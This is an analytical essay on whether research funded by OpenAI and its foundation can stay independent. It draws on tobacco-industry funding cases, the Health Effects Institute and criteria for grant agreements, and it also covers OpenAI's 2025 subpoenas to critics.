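Researchers need an AI company's permission to study its unreleased models or millions of its users' real conversations. The money is also hard to replace. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the $1.5 billion that the US government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI. Some of the AI safety and ethics experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that industry research was neutral, but one also remarked that the AI safety community thinks much of the good work has come from outside traditional universities.

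Company money doesn't always stop researchers from criticising the company, either. One author of the 2026 study of social media research had worked on a $50,000 Meta grant, and two belong to a research centre that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. The paper discloses these ties and is still very critical of both companies' influence. Neither company paid for it, so it is better evidence that researchers remain free to criticise past funders than that a company will knowingly fund criticism of itself.

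Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the news organisation ProPublica, makes a more general argument against refusing money in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). He argues that a newsroom that bans certain donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse all the others. He would accept corporate gifts but urges caution about OpenAI, which, together with its foundation, has provided US newsrooms with $25 million in a few years. Universities face a similar problem, since almost every large donor's fortune came from some business.

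Refusing the companies' money can also leave work undone. Without it, for example, the Simons Foundation's programme would have much less to spend on helping mathematicians make sense of AI-written results.

A slightly biased study is often better than no study, provided that readers know who paid for it and can allow for the bias. This argument is weaker when sponsored research crowds out independent work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with company ties got about twice as much attention from scientists, journalists and policymakers as independent ones. In their 2025 article, they call for journals to enforce disclosure and for governments to give independent researchers more data, but not for a complete separation of companies and universities. That seems right, because a complete separation would cut researchers off from the systems they most need to study.

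### From drug companies to a foundation

The Cochrane figures don't apply to most of what the OpenAI Foundation funds. A drug company sponsoring a trial wants its product to do well, while an Alzheimer's trial or a new way to detect viruses can fail without embarrassing OpenAI. The unrestricted grants to community groups aren't for testing a product, and the groups can use any company's tools.

The comparison is much closer for research on whether chatbots harm children, whether AI is putting people out of work, or whether OpenAI's models are safe. A bad result in this research could hurt sales or lead to new laws, and the foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, would share the loss.

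Unlike a drug company, the OpenAI Foundation has a charitable duty to help AI benefit humanity. A drug company's directors would struggle to justify paying for research that could ruin sales of their best-selling product. The foundation's directors could easily justify a study that exposed harm from ChatGPT, since finding and fixing the harm would serve that duty. But nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, and a court would rarely overrule their choice of grants, so the duty does little to make them fund such research.

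Existing studies don't show how much this duty helps. Trišović and Sivaloganathan put charities such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation in the same "private" category as Google and Nvidia, so their results don't separate charities from companies. A more useful study would compare what researchers conclude about Novo Nordisk's medicines when their funding comes from the company, from the foundation that controls it or from unconnected funders. If the foundation's grantees reached the same conclusions as researchers with unconnected funders, that would be good evidence that a charity can own a company without passing on the company's bias.

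Until then, the choice of questions is a bigger worry than the results. The foundation can leave every grantee free to publish and still decide which subjects it funds. An intermediary solves only part of this problem. OpenAI has no say in which projects the UK's Alignment Project supports, but it chose to give $7.5 million to a fund for alignment research rather than, for example, one that studies how chatbots affect teenagers.

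The foundation will face this choice in its work on young people. It could pay for research on how parents can teach children to use chatbots well, or on which features of ChatGPT keep children using it for too long. Both are worth studying, but the second is more likely to show that OpenAI should change its product.

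## How can the independence of a grant be tested?

Outsiders can test a grant's independence by finding out who controls each step of the research, from choosing the question to publishing the answer. Public health researchers have worked out what to check, because they had to decide whether anyone should do research with tobacco companies' money. Many of the documents needed for the same checks on the OpenAI Foundation's programmes are not public.

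### Eight criteria

In 2009 Cohen, Zeller and colleagues published eight criteria in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*. The work grew out of a 30-person workshop that included both people who took tobacco money and people who thought nobody in the field should. Tobacco is an extreme case, since a US federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. But the criteria are useful for other industries, because most of them can be checked without guessing at a sponsor's motives.

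People with no stake in the results should choose the research questions. Cohen and colleagues warn that even money with "no strings attached" can influence what researchers study, because they may feel obliged to the funder.

The selection process should be transparent and independent. The programme should publish its deadlines, scoring criteria and the members of its review committee. The reviewers should not work for the industry, even as contractors.

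Researchers should compete for grants on scientific merit. This makes it harder for a foundation to reward friends, and it keeps out weak studies, which are easier to misuse.

**Data and publication.** Researchers should own their data and be free to publish whatever they find. In medicine, journals encourage sponsors to register trials in advance, so that others can notice if the results are never published.

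The programme needs a board that has no ties to the sponsor and doesn't need the sponsor's approval. A separate committee of experts can then set the agenda.

Applicants and reviewers should follow a written conflict-of-interest policy that someone enforces. It should require them to disclose payments such as consulting fees, and it should ban some ties completely. For example, Cohen and colleagues would ban researchers from owning shares in the company whose product they are evaluating. The OpenAI Foundation itself owns about a quarter of OpenAI and can choose who gets money to study OpenAI's products.

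A sponsor can use research grants to look respectable to courts, lawmakers and job applicants. The programme should keep this public relations gain small where it works against public health. This criterion is the hardest to measure, because a useful grant also makes its donor look good.

**Feasibility.** Someone has to be willing and able to set the programme up.

Feasibility tends to conflict with the other seven criteria. Cohen and colleagues compared four ways to get research money from tobacco companies. A special tax or licence fee did very well on independence, because the companies can't choose the grantees or take credit for the results, but it needs a new law. Court-ordered payments also did well, but someone has to win or settle a lawsuit first. Voluntary gifts through an independent body came next. Gifts made directly to universities were the least acceptable, although they were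 the easiest to arrange.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants most resemble gifts made through an independent body, because the foundation is legally separate from the company. Tobacco companies used this model several times, and Cohen and colleagues say it failed largely because the body was not really independent or the barriers between sponsor and grants were too weak. The foundation has the same weakness, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

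The other models could also work for AI. California has long funded tobacco research with a dedicated tax and could tax AI companies in the same way. The state is also suing OpenAI for money over the Hugging Face breach, and a settlement could include a research fund that OpenAI doesn't control. Neither side appears to have proposed one yet.

### The Health Effects Institute

Cohen and colleagues use the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, to show that industry money can support respected science. One of them worked there, so their praise needs some outside confirmation.

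The institute started because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry did not trust each other's research. A 1977 change to the US Clean Air Act required carmakers to test the health effects of emissions. The EPA and the industry then produced what the institute's president called "dueling, defensive science" (Greenbaum, 2022, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*). They set up the institute together in 1980.

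The EPA and the industry pay equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's core budget, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*. The EPA's share was $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The industry's half comes from many companies. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 24 in 1986. If they had paid equally, each would have supplied about 2% of the core budget, so a carmaker that disliked a study could have done little damage by leaving.

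Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute can comment on its research plan, which it renews every five years, but they have no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing studies. One committee of scientists selects projects by competition, and another reviews the results. Both committees are independent of the sponsors and of each other, according to the institute's *About HEI*. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with the review committee's commentary.

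The best-known test of the Health Effects Institute's independence came when the EPA, industry and Congress asked for a new analysis of two large American studies that had linked air pollution to earlier deaths. Carmakers and other polluters had a lot to lose, because the studies supported stricter limits. The institute gave an independent team access to all the data, and in 2000 the team broadly confirmed the original findings. This is better evidence of independence than an organisational chart, because half of the institute's core funding came from carmakers, who would have preferred a different answer.

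The design has weaknesses. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the board, and sponsors can still influence the agenda through the five-year plan. The institute also depends on the EPA for half of its core funding, so a government that lost interest in air pollution could hurt it far more than any carmaker. HigherGov, a database of US government contracts and grants, lists an EPA award towards the plan for 2025 to 2030.

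The balance between sponsors matters more than the committees. A regulator and the companies it regulates want different things from the science, so each has a reason to object if the other gets too much influence. None of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes has a sponsor with opposing interests. Sharing the cost with Anthropic would help only partly. The two companies would watch each other closely if a study ranked their models, but both would gain from research that made AI in general look safe.

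The institute also takes no position on policy, because its board worries that people would see later results as a defence of an earlier opinion. Copying this rule would seriously limit AI safety groups, because an evaluator that finds a model dangerous may need to recommend that the company not release it.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The tobacco company Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and promised it $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total. On paper, it met most of the criteria. According to the World Economic Forum's *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* page, the foundation's bylaws guaranteed an independent research agenda, independent governance and ownership of its data, and barred tobacco companies from influencing how it spent its money.

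Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone checked those assurances against the foundation's governing documents in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*. They found many loopholes, especially on conflicts of interest, and concluded that the foundation "cannot be regarded as independent". One of their main objections was that the company and the foundation's future president had negotiated its purpose in private, so no later committee could choose the agenda freely. The president then appointed the board, whose members each received $50,000 a year, according to *Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire*, a study of news coverage of the foundation.

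That purpose was to study alternatives to cigarettes and "tobacco harm reduction", which includes moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes. Philip Morris sells some of those products. The company had to keep paying only while the foundation left this purpose unchanged, according to Tobacco Tactics, a research site run by the University of Bath. Even if every grantee had been completely free to publish, the foundation would still have had good reason not to fund, for example, research on preventing people from taking up nicotine.

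The original agreement described the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as "free from influence" by Philip Morris. In 2020, a new agreement weakened this to "free from improper influence" and allowed the two to exchange information. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) report the change in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, which draws on more than 700 items collected over four years. They also found that on one publishing platform, where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees. The grantee gave a wholly positive review without declaring the connection, while the other reviewer asked for several changes.

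Legg and colleagues also sorted the funded research into seven types that help an industry, including studies that blame individuals for harm and studies that aim to make a product less harmful without reducing its use. A finding that helps an industry may still be true. Some smokers, for example, may be better off switching to e-cigarettes. The problem was that one company had decided in advance to fund that side of the debate.

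AI resilience is uncomfortably similar in that it leaves out work on slowing AI down. But the OpenAI Foundation has a much broader purpose, and its board could fund such work without asking the company. If it never does, that will be the board's choice rather than the result of a clause in an agreement.

The two companies also differ in how much they can punish their foundations. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, Philip Morris paid its foundation $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022, far below the original $80 million. OpenAI can't cut its foundation's income this way because the foundation already owns its shares, though OpenAI can still affect how much those shares are worth.

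In 2023 Philip Morris ended the agreement with a last payment of $122.5 million, which brought its total for the year to $140 million. The foundation later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and promised to refuse tobacco money, according to *Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed* (2024) by Expose Tobacco, a campaign group. A final payment removes one kind of pressure, since the company can no longer threaten to stop paying. But Expose Tobacco wasn't satisfied, and pointed out in *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) that no large new donor had appeared.

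The foundation was right to publish both its original agreement with Philip Morris and the amended version. Outsiders noticed the word "improper" only because they could compare the two. By contrast, the contract behind the OpenAI Foundation's safety powers is still secret.

### Four AI programmes

The table applies every criterion except feasibility to three of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes and to a research network on children's safety that OpenAI supports. "Not public" means no known published document settles the point. "Not announced" means OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover the point, though the network's own documents may.

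| | People-First AI Fund | Public Data for Health | Economic Futures | Child-safety network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation | Company |
| Agenda | Foundation sets the themes; grantees decide how to spend the money | Foundation decides which kinds of data to fund | Foundation, partly through its own economics lab | A charter sets out a research programme; OpenAI's money supports measurement tools |
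| Selection and competition | Open calls, but the board chose $9.5 million of grants itself; reviewers not public | Reviewers and scoring not public | Not public | Not announced |
| Data | Few grants are for research | Open to other researchers | Not public | Not announced |
| Freedom to publish | Grant agreements not public | Datasets will be published; rights over other findings not public | Not public | Teams control their conclusions; negative findings will be published |
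| Governance | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Not announced |
| Conflicts of interest | Policy for grants not public | Policy for grants not public | Policy for grants not public | Charter includes safeguards for independence |
| Public relations gain | High; hundreds of local groups receive money | Moderate; some of the data is also useful to OpenAI | High; OpenAI has a stake in the policies studied | Moderate; OpenAI mentions it alongside its views on new laws |

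The People-First AI Fund does badly on several rows, but this matters less than it seems to because most of its grants don't pay for research. It matters more for the many newsrooms the fund supports, since a newsroom that covers OpenAI needs the same freedom to publish as a scientist.

Public Data for Health has the best protection against biased results, because other scientists can check a dataset that anyone may download. They can't see which datasets the foundation decided not to fund, which is a small worry for a study of tumours but would be a much bigger one for a study of chatbots.

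Economic Futures needs protection most, since its findings could hurt OpenAI. It also has the most gaps in the table. Some gaps exist because the programme is new, so the foundation can still fill them before it signs most of its grants. It could start by naming its reviewers and publishing a standard grant agreement.

### Two sets of rules for research on children

The child-safety network has the clearest promise on publication. OpenAI signed a charter at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026 and committed $2 million to the network, which belongs to the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* points out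 that the announcement names no teams and gives no timetable.

Measurement tools are good for a company to fund through a network it shares with others, but they need close attention because whoever defines a measure influences every later study that uses it. If researchers measure a chatbot's effect on teenagers by counting harmful answers, for example, they could miss a model that answers every question safely but keeps a lonely 14-year-old talking until three in the morning.

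Two months earlier, the company had offered $5 million for research on teenagers under quite different rules, set out in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). A panel of "internal experts and advisors" chooses the projects, partly by how well they complement OpenAI's own research. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report and, in early 2027, an update with early findings where appropriate. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it.

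Some of these rules threaten independence less than they may seem to. OpenAI may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT, and these are the most likely to find problems with it, even if the preference could sound like marketing. Applicants are asked to disclose conflicts of interest, and the call favours projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings are favourable to AI companies. An early report does little harm if OpenAI can read it but not change or block it.

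The main weakness is that grantees can choose whether to publish. If ten teams finish their studies and the three with the worst news for OpenAI decide not to publish, the public sees seven reassuring papers, and nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI could fix this by publishing all the final reports itself, as the Health Effects Institute does. OpenAI agreed to the publication of negative findings in November, so it evidently doesn't consider such a rule impractical.

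### What a grantee can ask for

A university or nonprofit can protect itself in the grant agreement. The most important clauses concern data and publication. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* argues that researchers can avoid improper interference if they own the data and can publish without the sponsor's approval. They can still take technical advice from the sponsor, as long as they make the final decision. A careful grantee of a lab or its foundation could ask for these terms:

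- The grantee owns the data and may publish any result. The funder may see a draft for up to 30 days to point out errors or confidential information, but can't block it.
- The grantee may name the funder, the amount and the main terms from the day both sides sign.
- Payments follow a fixed schedule over several years. The funder can stop them for misuse of the money, but not because of a finding or a public statement.
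- The grantee may criticise the funder and the company, and may recommend new laws or a halt to a model's release.
- The funder needs permission to use the grantee's name in publicity.
- Access to models comes under a separate agreement that continues if the grant ends.

The right to name the funder would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose makers needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company had funded it. Fixed payments help because a sponsor that can leave at any time can exert pressure without making a threat. The Health Effects Institute normally has five-year agreements with its sponsors, which reduce this pressure and may be intended to.

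Such terms are realistic, since the OpenAI Foundation already lets SecureBio publish freely. But SecureBio is an established group that other donors want to fund. A new organisation with only one funding offer will find it harder to insist on these terms, so the foundation has good reason to include them in every agreement without being asked.

### How much would it hurt to lose the funder?

Good clauses in a grant agreement do little to protect a grantee's independence if it can't survive without the next grant. A nonprofit can work out how much it depends on a funder from its budget and its reserves, the savings it may spend on anything.

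A hypothetical safety group spends $8 million a year and has $2 million in reserves. The OpenAI Foundation gives it $3 million a year, or 37.5% of its budget. If that grant ended and spending stayed the same, the group would be short $250,000 a month, so its reserves would last eight months.

| Income lost | Share of budget | Monthly shortfall | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's $3 million | 37.5% | $250,000 | 8 months |
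| The same, plus $1 million from Anthropic employees | 50% | $333,000 | 6 months |
| All income | 100% | $667,000 | 3 months |

To survive a year without the grant, the group needs reserves equal to one year of its payments, here $3 million. A group that can't build up such a reserve should take a smaller grant, ask for more notice before the grant ends, or find other donors first.

The middle row matters because separate donors can withdraw at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's employees both have most of their wealth in AI companies, so a fall in AI stocks could reduce both sources of income in the same month. A report that embarrassed the whole industry could have the same effect.

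The calculation should also cover the team that does the work. The OpenAI Foundation's money may be a tiny part of a large university's income and still pay every salary in one laboratory. The professor who decides whether to publish would then depend on a grant that the university could easily do without.

### Why take the money, and why refuse it?

The evaluator METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to their models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes an obvious reason to be lenient with a company, but METR still has another, because it depends on the companies for access.

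Thomas Eissenberg, one of Cohen's co-authors, has made a respectable case for the opposite policy. He argues that tobacco companies should pay for research that evaluates their products, because otherwise the public or charities subsidise them. Donors likewise subsidise OpenAI when they pay METR to find faults in a model that earns the company billions of dollars. Cohen and colleagues propose collecting the money from companies but sending it through a truly independent body, or making the payments compulsory.

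The Youth AI Safety Institute is trying a version of this. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, launched it in May 2026 to test how safe AI products are for children and publish the results. Its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest, but Common Sense says they have no role in deciding its research (Duffy, 2026, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*). Its initial budget was $20 million a year. If the OpenAI Foundation supplied a quarter of that, the institute would need $5 million in reserves to replace a year of the foundation's funding.

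Common Sense compares the institute to car crash testing, which pushed manufacturers to make safer cars. But insurers fund the best-known American crash tests of this kind, and they save money when cars are safer. The institute gets part of its money from companies whose products it will judge. Its first bad rating for ChatGPT will be a useful test of its independence, especially if the OpenAI Foundation renews its grant afterwards.

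Groups often refuse money to protect their reputation. *Heated tobacco products* reports that in January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced that they would not work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World because they regarded its money as tobacco money. Tobacco Tactics reports that BRAC, a large development organisation in Bangladesh, accepted a grant but later said it would return it, and that the University of Cape Town turned down further funding after pressure from its health faculty.

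A refusal policy needs to cover more than the company itself. *Conflicted and confused?*, a study of British universities, found that many policies against tobacco funding are too vague to show whether they cover gifts for teaching or a foundation financed by a tobacco company. Similarly, an AI evaluator's rule against payments from AI companies could allow a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a charity, or from an Anthropic employee's donor-advised fund. An evaluator should decide whether to accept such grants before anyone makes an offer, because the prospect of several million dollars could influence the decision.

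An organisation can refuse money from some labs and accept it from others. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*) that the 2025 restructuring had created "a bazillion conflicts of interest", since the same people could sit on both of OpenAI's boards. Her organisation is now due to receive $50 million from Anthropic for Bay Area nonprofits. It can defend accepting the money if its objection was to OpenAI's structure, but it will also have to show that it can still criticise Anthropic.

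### The subpoenas

In 2025, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven recipients that October, including the San Francisco Foundation, the advocacy group Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that monitors AI companies.

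Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, along with documents about a state AI safety bill that Encode supported.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

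Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, because Encode had filed a brief in the case and lawyers often demand documents from outsiders. It explains much less about why OpenAI requested documents on a state bill, or why it subpoenaed a group like the Midas Project that had filed nothing. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

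A subpoena can seriously harm a small group even if a judge later narrows it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the episode had made it hard for his group to get insurance. Legal fees can also drain a group's reserves. For the hypothetical safety group with $2 million in reserves, a $500,000 legal bill would cut the time it could survive without the OpenAI Foundation's grant from eight months to six.

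The subpoenas came from a lawsuit rather than a grant programme, and there is no evidence that the foundation has refused or withdrawn a grant because of criticism. But OpenAI's nonprofit was a defendant in that lawsuit and was taking applications for the first People-First grants in the same months. A nonprofit that depends on grants could easily conclude that criticising OpenAI is risky. The foundation could reduce that fear by promising in writing not to penalise applicants for criticising OpenAI or testifying against it, and by funding a few of OpenAI's critics.
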